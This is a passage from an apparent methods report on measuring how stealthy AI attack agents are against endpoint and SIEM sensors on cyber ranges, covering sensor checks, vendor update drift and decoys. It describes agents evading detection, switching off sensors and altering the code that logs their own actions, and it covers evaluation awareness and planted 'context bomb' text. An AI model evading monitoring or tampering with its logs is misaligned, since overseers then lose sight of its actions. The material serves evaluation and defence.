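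Testers should repeat the tests after every reset, because a restored machine may come back with an older configuration or a stopped forwarder. At three minutes each, 40 tests take two hours, which is short compared with a fifteen-hour attack run. But the tests can leave behind data that an attacker could use, such as a copy of LSASS's memory with passwords in it. They can also leave open alerts, which make Defender more sensitive. Testers need to clear both before the agent starts.

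A second round after the run, before the next reset, shows whether any sensor stopped working along the way.

### Heartbeats, clocks and late records

Atomic tests before and after a run can't show when a sensor failed in between. To narrow down the time, each machine can produce a heartbeat, a harmless event at a fixed interval. A scheduled task might start a small program every minute with the next serial number in its command line. If numbers 1 to 412 reach the SIEM and 413 doesn't, testers know roughly when records stopped arriving. The heartbeat checks the whole route from the machine to the SIEM, whereas a status page may show only that the sensor's service is running.

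Each log source needs its own heartbeat. A heartbeat that starts a program doesn't test whether Zeek still receives network traffic, so testers could also have each machine request a harmless web page at regular intervals.

Heartbeats can also measure delivery delay, but only if testers check the clocks separately. If a file server's clock is 20 seconds fast and its records take 30 seconds to arrive, the SIEM will show a delay of only 10 seconds, because the server stamps each record 20 seconds ahead. Testers should therefore correct each measured delay for the clock's error.

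The longest delay determines how long testers must wait before they mark a test as "no record". A delay can also explain a missing alert. A rule that searches only for events from the past nine minutes will miss a record that arrives ten minutes after its event, even though an analyst could find that record in the SIEM the next day.

### A worked example with 40 tests

In this hypothetical example, testers run 40 atomic tests on a range with four types of machine. The endpoint product is in detect-only mode, so it blocks nothing.

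| Machine | Tests | No record | Record only | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| File server | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Domain controller | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Linux server | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **12** | **13** | **15** |

The sensors recorded 28 of the 40 tests, or 70%, and 15 of those raised an alert. They recorded 27 of the 32 tests on the Windows machines but only one of the eight on the Linux server. So many failures on one machine probably have a single cause, such as missing audit rules, which the testers should fix before repeating the tests.

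Suppose the testers can't fix the problem in time and run the AI agent anyway. The agent completes its attack in ten steps, two of which raise alerts. The testers match each step to the atomic test for the same technique on the same type of machine.

| Result of the matching test | Agent's steps | Steps that raised an alert | What the other steps show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 2 | The agent may have avoided detection twice |
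| Record only | 3 | 0 | No alert appeared for the known attack either |
| No record | 3 | 0 | Nothing about stealth |

An accurate summary would be that the agent triggered alerts on two of the four steps where checks had shown the range could raise one. Reporting that it went undetected for 80% of its steps would be arithmetically correct but misleading. On three more steps, the agent used techniques that the sensors recorded without an alert, and testers can apply better rules to those records later.

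The last three steps took place on the Linux server, where the sensors had missed the same techniques in testing. The agent's transcript proves that the steps happened, but nobody can tell whether working sensors would have raised an alert. The testers should name these techniques and give the stealth score as a range. The agent went undetected for five of its ten steps if working sensors would have caught all three, and for eight if they would have caught none, so the score is between 50% and 80%.

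Counting the three steps as undetected would also distort comparisons between AI models. A model that happened to do most of its work on the Linux server would look stealthier than one that stayed on Windows.

### Sensor checks in AI experiments

Researchers have reported such checks in a few AI experiments. Prinos and Brush's control program ran seven automated checks before each experiment, including checks that every machine was reachable and connected to Defender.

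*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) sets stricter conditions. A run is accepted only if every required log contains data, the counters for lost records are at zero, and at least 95% of the file records can be matched to a file path. These conditions would catch a crashed or overloaded sensor, but a log full of ordinary events could meet them without containing any record of a particular attack.

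If an agent switches off a sensor during a stealth test, the run will fail the health check. Discarding that run would remove one of the agent's most successful attempts at hiding. Testers should publish the number of rejected runs and keep those in which the agent caused the fault.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the agents could alter the code that logged their own actions, so the researchers didn't rely on those logs alone. After each experiment, a separate script logged in to every virtual machine and checked for signs of compromise, such as running copies of the agent. Another program connected from the hypervisor to confirm the level of access the agent had gained. A similar check could reveal machines that an attack agent had taken over without leaving any record in the SIEM.

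Testers also need to decide how much change between two rounds of checks should stop a test. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a nightly check that replays simulated attacks and fails if any result is more than three standard deviations worse than usual. One detector normally caught 76% of attacks, with a spread of four percentage points. If that spread is one standard deviation, the detector would fail the check only if it caught less than 64%.

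When the researchers removed the entire layer of logs that records management commands, the same detector's rate fell from 78% to 64%. A loss that large would be right at the limit and might pass on that measure, though other measures might reveal it. Testers are safer comparing the coverage table entry by entry, because even one test that has stopped leaving a record is enough reason to investigate.

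### What a passed test leaves open

Atomic Red Team has been public since 2017, and endpoint vendors know its tests well. A product may detect the exact command in a test but miss the same attack when it is carried out with a different tool. Each test covers one procedure, and a technique can have dozens. In the LSASS example, a rule that looks for ProcDump would pass the test but wouldn't detect an AI agent that wrote its own program to read the memory.

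Testers can write private variants of the public tests for the most important techniques. They might rename the tool, replace it with their own code, or reach the same result through another Windows feature. If the public test raises an alert and the variant only leaves a log record, the coverage table should show both results. An agent's step that raises no alert then counts as possible evasion only if it resembles the version that did raise one.

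As with public detection rules, AI models may have seen the public tests in training, which is another reason to keep some variants private.

The labels in a coverage table can also go out of date. ATT&CK version 19 came out on 28 April 2026, and Atomic Red Team adopted it on 2 May. Testers should state the ATT&CK version and record each test's exact command so another laboratory can repeat the check even if the technique's number changes.

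A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If a sensor doesn't record a well-known public attack that definitely ran, it will probably miss quieter versions too.

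## Whether results can be repeated after products update

Sensor checks show only what a product could detect on the day of the test. The files that define which behaviour CrowdStrike's Falcon looks for change several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). If testers run one AI model in March and a newer one in September, the two models face different versions of the product, even if the range and policies are the same.

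### How often each part changes

The table takes Defender's update rates from Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*. Its CrowdStrike figures come from CrowdStrike itself and from a customer, Mount Holyoke College, in *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*.

| Part | Microsoft Defender | CrowdStrike Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the machine | Monthly | About ten times a year, plus long-term versions in June and December |
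| Scanning engine or local models | Monthly | With each new sensor version |
| Signatures and behavioural content | Up to several times a day | Several times a day |

Machines in the same range may receive Defender software updates at different times. Microsoft assigns each device an update channel unless the customer chooses one, and some channels receive updates earlier than others. Testers should put every machine on the same channel.

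Models on the vendor's servers can change without any update reaching the machine. Microsoft says Defender also downloads extra signatures from the cloud between regular updates, so testers can't tell everything it can detect from the signature version alone. Testers could clear these extra signatures before each attack with a command Microsoft publishes.

The detection rules in a SIEM change more slowly. Elastic (2025) aims to release new and revised rules every 14 days. Elastic's *Downloadable rule updates* lists five new and six updated rules for 10 December 2024, then 20 new and ten updated rules for 8 January 2025. At that average of about 20 changes per release, two AI models tested six months apart would face about 120 rule changes if releases came monthly, or 270 if they came every two weeks. Two releases are too few for a reliable estimate. Even one rule change can matter a lot.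 In December 2023, version 1 of an Elastic rule about unfamiliar programs contacting the internet raised an average of 4,660 alerts a month, while version 5, released a month earlier, raised 298. Different customers were using the two versions, so the new wording may not explain the whole difference.

That rule also depends on the network's history, because it raises an alert only for a program that hasn't appeared there before. If two AI agents run a program with the same name from the same folder, the rule may catch only the first agent. Testers need to clear this history between runs, along with Defender's leftover alerts, which have the opposite effect.

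### Falcon's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The update is a well-documented example of detection content changing while the sensor version stayed the same.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of content. Sensor Content includes the machine-learning models that run on the computer, and it changes only when the customer installs a new sensor version. Rapid Response Content comes from the cloud and contains patterns of behaviour for the sensor to record, flag or block. Customers could keep their sensors one or two versions behind the newest, but that setting didn't apply to Rapid Response Content.

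On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which could check for misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike sent one pattern for these checks on 5 March and three more in April. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent another two to target malicious pipes that common attack frameworks were using.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the patterns, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read it past the end of its list in memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike reversed the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

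The four earlier patterns worked as CrowdStrike intended. An AI agent that used a suspicious named pipe could therefore have gone unnoticed in a test on 1 March and triggered an alert in a test on 1 May, although both reports would have given the sensor version as 7.11. Published tests often give little more detail than the version number. For example, AV-Comparatives identified Falcon in its 2025 report as version 7.24, tested in April and May. At several updates a day, Falcon's content could have changed more than a hundred times in those two months.

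### What customers can now hold back

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive it. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate schedules for different groups of machines, a dashboard that shows when each machine last received an update, and an option to pin content to a specific version.

CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* divides content into four categories. Customers can take each category early, at general release or up to 72 hours later, or they can pin it. They can also pause updates for every category except system-critical content. Testers who want a fixed product should pin all four. The "rapid response" category refers to allow and block lists, so it may not include the behavioural patterns that caused the outage.

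Pinning a version may not let a second laboratory repeat the test a year later. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies* includes a query for the versions customers can pin, and the version used in the original test may no longer be among them. Pinning also doesn't stop changes on CrowdStrike's servers.

Defender's customers can delay updates or roll back the signatures, engine and platform. However, Microsoft stops supporting an engine or platform once it is more than two versions old, which takes about three months at one release a month. One reason, according to Microsoft's *MC732103*, is that new detection logic depends on newer engines. A range with an old engine and today's signatures would look up to date but miss attacks that Defender would catch on an ordinary computer.

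Testers should therefore record every version number separately. On 4 September 2026, for example, Microsoft's download page listed signature version 1.459.49.0, engine version 1.1.26080.3 and platform version 4.18.26080.3. Defender's EDR sensor has its own updates. A fifteen-hour run could easily span a content update, so testers should save each machine's version numbers at the start and end.

### How an update changes a model's score

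Sigma's October 2025 release could have made some AI agents seem easier to detect and others harder. The release added Invoke-RestMethod, a PowerShell command that can download files, to two rules about web requests (SigmaHQ, 2025). An agent that used this command to fetch its tools might have triggered neither rule in September but both in October.

The same release narrowed a rule for LaZagne, a program that extracts saved passwords. The old rule also matched file fingerprints common to programs packaged with PyInstaller, which turns Python scripts into standalone programs. An agent that packaged its own Python tool this way could have triggered the LaZagne rule by accident. After the update, the same agent would look stealthier even though its behaviour had not changed.

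SigmaHQ also removed a rule about PowerShell downloads because another rule duplicated it. This shouldn't affect whether a SIEM catches such a download, but it would reduce the number of alerts. Testers who compare alert counts over several months could mistake that reduction for better stealth by the attack agent.

A commercial product's detection may also have changed in response to the first model's runs. A later model that writes similar programs would then look less stealthy, although it might have evaded the original product as well as the first model did.

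### Five remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | What testers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen disk image | Keeps everything on the machine the same | Cloud detection, since a sensor that reconnects may update itself |
| Pinned versions | Keep the sensor and its content the same while connected | Control over the vendor's servers and, eventually, the vendor's support |
| Old model as a control | Shows how much the product has changed | Time and money for the extra runs |
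| Interleaved runs | Expose both models to similar product changes | A fair comparison with models tested in earlier months |
| Rescoring stored telemetry | Applies the same rules to old and new runs | Any measure of blocking or of the vendor's cloud models |

Freezing and rescoring work best with open rules. Elastic's *Update v8.19.28* gives a version number for each changed rule, so testers can state exactly which versions they used. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Product Updates*, Elastic's product now also keeps a history of rule changes and lets users reverse them with one click.

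Interleaving works only if the order is fair. If model A always runs before model B, any alerts or blocked accounts that the clean-up missed will affect only B. Testers can reverse the order in every second pair (A, B, B, A). They could also run both models at the same time on two copies of the range, if both copies receive updates on the same schedule.

A control model is the only one of these remedies that lets testers measure a change on the vendor's servers. It must be able to finish the attack, and it must sometimes avoid detection, because testers can't tell whether the product has become stricter if it already catches the model in every run. An open-weight model is a safe choice because testers can keep their own copy, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its servers. Testers also have to keep the prompts, tools and surrounding software the same, or the results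 will reflect those changes as well as the product's.

A scripted attack is a cheaper control, but it would miss a change to any rule that its commands don't touch.

### A worked example with a control model

In a hypothetical example, testers run an AI model on a cyber range 40 times in March and count the runs in which it reaches its goal without triggering an alert. In September, they test a newer model on the same range and rerun the older one as a control.

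| | Product in March | Product in September |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Newer model | Not tested | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Without the control runs, the testers would compare 60% with 45% and conclude that the newer model was 15 percentage points less stealthy. The control shows that the older model's score fell by 25 points between March and September. Against the same September product, the newer model did 10 points better:

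**Apparent change (−15) = product change (−25) + model difference (+10)**

The product probably became stricter, because the 25-point fall is larger than its margin of error, about 21 points. The 10-point difference between the models has a similar margin, so it could easily be chance. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 180 runs of each model. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 360 runs would cost about $60,000.

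The calculation also assumes that the updates affected both models equally. If the vendor had studied the older model's runs in March and written rules against the tools it used most, the updates would hurt the older model more than the newer one. The September scores would still fairly compare the two models against the September product, but they wouldn't show which model was better at hiding in general. A second control model, whose runs the vendor had never seen, would help testers detect this problem.

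### Testing against both a frozen and a current product

A frozen product soon stops representing current defences. Falcon's content changes several times a day, so an AI model that evades a March copy in December has evaded a version that few customers still run. Its score is a poor measure of the danger to a company in December.

This objection is weaker for the parts that customers update themselves. Mount Holyoke College explains that, by default, Falcon stays one version behind the newest, so a typical sensor is a little more than 30 days old. In February 2024, Elastic's customers were running seven versions of its rule about unfamiliar programs at the same time. A range with the newest version of everything would also differ from what many real companies run.

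Testers can report results against both a frozen version of a product and the current one. The frozen version gives a stable basis for comparing models over time, and the current version gives a better idea of how each model would fare now. Suppose the testers in the example had kept a working copy of the March product, and the newer model had avoided alerts in 22 of 40 runs against it, or 55%. The newer model would score 5 points below the older one against the March product but 10 points above it against the September product. A report that covered only one version would hide this reversal, which might be due to chance or to updates that targeted the older model's methods.

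Testers can't keep a complete copy of the March version of a product that relies on its vendor's servers. They could instead freeze an open-source stack such as Wazuh and use a commercial product for the current condition. They could still compare models within each condition, but a difference between the two conditions could come from the kind of tool as well as its age.

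## Decoy credentials and decoy hosts as sensors

A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or record that no legitimate user touches, so any use of it is suspicious. A decoy host, or honeypot, applies the same idea to a whole machine. A decoy password works the same way six months after testers plant it, because vendor updates don't change what counts as using it.

Decoys also need little tuning. Any contact with a decoy raises an alert, so there is no threshold to set, and the simulated staff in a range have no reason to use one. Decoys still need some upkeep, because a vulnerability scanner or backup program may access them during routine work.

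A decoy can report to the range's own SIEM without a vendor's cloud. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a stolen decoy credential can send a signal when someone uses it, even if nobody noticed the break-in. In a sealed range like Zero Energy, that signal would never reach an outside service, so testers need decoys that leave a record in a local log.

### Where decoys go and what reports a touch

| Decoy | Where an intruder would find it | What reports the touch |
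|---|---|---|
| Password | Saved on the first office computer | A failed logon wherever the intruder tries it |
| File | A shared folder on the file server | A file-access record |
| Directory account | The domain's list of accounts | A logon attempt or a request for a login ticket |
| Cloud key | A script or configuration file | The cloud provider's log of requests |
| Cloud storage | The company's cloud account | A log of reads of stored files |
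| Host | Beside the real servers | Any connection to it |

In the stolen-password attack on a file server, the intruder could encounter a decoy while searching the office computer for passwords, choosing a server to connect to, or opening files on that server.

Some decoys produce no log entries under default settings. Windows records failed logons by default, so a decoy password needs only a detection rule that matches its account name. But Windows doesn't record who opens a decoy file until testers turn on file auditing and apply it to that file. For decoy cloud storage like that in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), testers need to turn on CloudTrail's optional logging of file reads. Testers should therefore include every decoy in their sensor checks.

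Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has matched its products to steps in the AI attack on Hugging Face. For example, it would have put fake secrets in the Amazon data store that the agents searched, and fake keys in Hugging Face's software build system. This is useful for deciding where to place decoys, but it doesn't prove that the agents would have fallen for them.

### Professional hackers in the Tularosa study

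The best-known evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked identical copies of a test network. The study had four conditions, which varied whether the network had decoys and whether participants were told that there might be deception (Ferguson-Walter, 2022, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*).

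When decoys were present on Tularosa's network, every participant triggered a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine, and 52% of commands targeted decoys. But the network had 50 real machines and 50 decoys, so someone who chose targets at random would have done about the same. The result suggests that the professionals couldn't tell decoys from real machines, but it is a poor guide to how often a few decoys would catch an intruder. Someone who connects to three machines at random has an 88% chance of touching a decoy on this network, but only a 25% chance on a network with five decoys and 50 real machines.

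An earlier case study is better evidence that decoys can attract attackers. A three-person red team aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. The team concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable.

Warning participants about possible deception also changed their behaviour. On the Tularosa network with decoys, warned participants targeted twice as many decoys on average as unwarned ones, and 25% of the warned group tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 53% of the group with neither decoys nor a warning. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

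Like AISI's The Last Ones, Tularosa had no live defenders and no penalty for noisy activity. Ferguson-Walter also thinks the short time limit probably made many participants less cautious, so real intruders might touch fewer decoys.

### The NCSC's trials

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run a pilot project with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of decoys and related tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the NCSC found that the tools need constant fine-tuning, and that badly configured ones may miss threats and create a false sense of security. This qualifies the claim that decoys need little tuning. A decoy password has no threshold to adjust, but someone still has to keep it believable and check that using it triggers an alert.

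The trials revealed more about the difficulties of running decoys than about how many intruders decoys catch. The NCSC found that results are hard to measure, and that 90% of organisations would rather not advertise their decoys, although attackers who know about them may become less confident.

### How often AI agents touch decoys

An AI agent may never touch a decoy if it finds what it needs elsewhere. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model a web service that leaked a real key through a debugging page. In two sessions, the service also had decoys, including a backup file with a fake key. Both times, the model took the real key and exported the protected records within six requests, without touching a decoy.

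Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, which an even smaller model used in 19 of 20 sessions. A tester who ran only the first version might have called the agent stealthy, when it had no need to look further. Reports should therefore list both the decoys on the agent's route and the ones it touched.

Larger models do touch decoys, but how often depends on the decoy. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set four models to attack 15 web applications, each with clues that led to a decoy machine. One version of the decoy used Cowrie, a free honeypot with a fixed set of files and scripted replies. Another used AgentSnare, in which a small language model generates new files and records as the attacker explores. The table gives the share of each attacker's tool calls that went to the decoy.

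| Attacking model | Cowrie | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.9% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 59.3% |

GLM-5.3 spent the least time on Cowrie and the most on AgentSnare, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Testers who used only one kind of decoy could therefore rank the two models in either order, depending on which decoy they chose. These percentages also measure how much time the agent spent on a decoy, but a decoy works as a sensor if the agent touches it even once.

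Fixed traps have had mixed results as a defence. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) protected all 11 of their practice machines with traps designed for AI agents. When Wang and colleagues planted 13 fixed traps, drawing partly on that work, their attackers succeeded in 29 of 60 pairings of model and application, the same number as without traps. Newer models may be better at ignoring such traps, but the tasks also differed, and Wang and colleagues were promoting their own system.

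*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly decoys exposed an attacker. The main attacker was ARTEX, an AI attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. The defence identified as an attacker any client that touched a decoy or sent an attack pattern to a page that the defenders had predicted would be vulnerable. In 51 valid runs with fixed decoys, ARTEX first exposed itself by touching a decoy or fake page in 23 and by sending an attack pattern in the other 28. The median time to detection was 27 seconds on one set of applications and 20 seconds on the other.

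A harmless program that followed links on the same sites was never mistaken for an attacker in 117 runs. But it didn't log in, search or upload files, so it was an easy test for false alarms. Ghifiardi found a more worrying case, in which a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used the fake one it found on the debugging page. A coding agent that testers add to a range to simulate ordinary activity could set off decoys in the same way.

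Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports the highest detection rate. It ran ten frontier models 951 times in an Amazon cloud range. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy had raised a warning first. Tracebit sells these decoys and designed the test, so the figure probably reflects better placement than most customers would manage.

### Recognising a trap and touching it anyway

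*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, where Prinos and Brush work, summarises a test of whether AI models recognise traps. The company showed 21 models short extracts from file listings, web server logs and similar records, and the models marked the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps. The models chose to attack 78.5% of the traps, while 47 human red teamers chose to attack 37%.

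Models that identified a trap in their reasoning still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion about 98% of the traps and attacked 73%. Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion about only 10% and attacked 68%.

But marking a line on the questionnaire carries no risk. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn without tools or memory. When Roh and colleagues had Opus 4.8 attack working applications, it never submitted a planted secret as its result in 80 runs with decoys. Their instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and it may have touched decoys without submitting what it found. Even so, the questionnaire is a weak guide to what a working agent would do.

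ARTEX was easier to fool, reporting a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those, its report called a different item a decoy. Testers should score decoys from the logs, as with other measures of stealth.

### When decoys change the attack

Decoys can make an agent easier to detect, but they can also make it look less capable. Tracebit (2026) planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Across four models, runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and some agents stopped early while exploitable targets remained.

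A warning alone can have a similar effect. hrbrmstr describes a Tracebit study, modelled on Tularosa, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a model searching program code for flaws found fewer real ones after such a warning, even when the code contained no decoys.

Testers who want decoys to act only as sensors should avoid planting false reports or what SecurityBrief UK calls a context bomb, which is text in a decoy meant to make the model refuse to continue. Such text may be a good defence, but it ends the behaviour the testers are trying to measure.

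Even plain decoys may suggest to a model that it is in a test. A model that finds a dozen tempting passwords in a small network, for example, might conclude that it is being tested and behave differently from then on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's existing work on whether models can tell tests from real use.

Tularosa's four conditions would help measure this. Testers could run the same model with and without decoys, and with and without a warning, and compare its behavior. An AI model can take part in all four conditions without learning from earlier ones if testers clear its stored memory. Roh and colleagues used one copy of ARTEX throughout, and its tools returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 runs.

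### What counts as a hit

An agent that opens a decoy file may be curious, careless or checking a suspicion. Testers can learn more by recording whether the agent saw the decoy, opened it or used its contents than by only counting hits. In Roh and colleagues' experiments with ARTEX, their software extracted a planted secret in 55 runs. ARTEX ignored the secret in 18 of these, questioned it in seven and reported it as genuine in 30.

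Published decoys, like published detection rules, may lose their value if they appear in a model's training data. In the last phase of the earlier case study, the red team read the decoy system's user guide beforehand and avoided detection, but had to work more slowly. Roh and colleagues generate new fake values for every run, and testers can also change the decoys' names and locations.

Decoys also make a range better defended than most companies, because few organisations use them, according to the NCSC. Testers can account for this by scoring decoy hits separately from product alerts. As a precedent, *WiP* (2024) reports that MITRE evaluated two vendors specifically for deception in 2022 and published what happened for each attack technique without giving a score.

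In a hypothetical test of 40 attack runs, the results might look like this:

| | Product raised an alert | Product raised no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched a decoy | 8 runs | 18 runs |
| Agent touched no decoy | 4 runs | 10 runs |

The product detected the agent in 12 runs (30%), and the decoys detected it in 26 (65%). Together they detected it in 30 runs (75%). The 75% applies only to a company with both defences, and a company without decoys could expect a rate closer to 30%.

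The 30% may still be slightly wrong for that company, because decoys can affect the product's alerts. In Tularosa, participants triggered 42% more IDS alerts per person when decoys were present. An AI agent that tries a fake password on ten servers might trigger a product alert about failed logons, or spend time on a decoy it would otherwise have spent on a real server. Testers need some runs without decoys to measure the product by itself.
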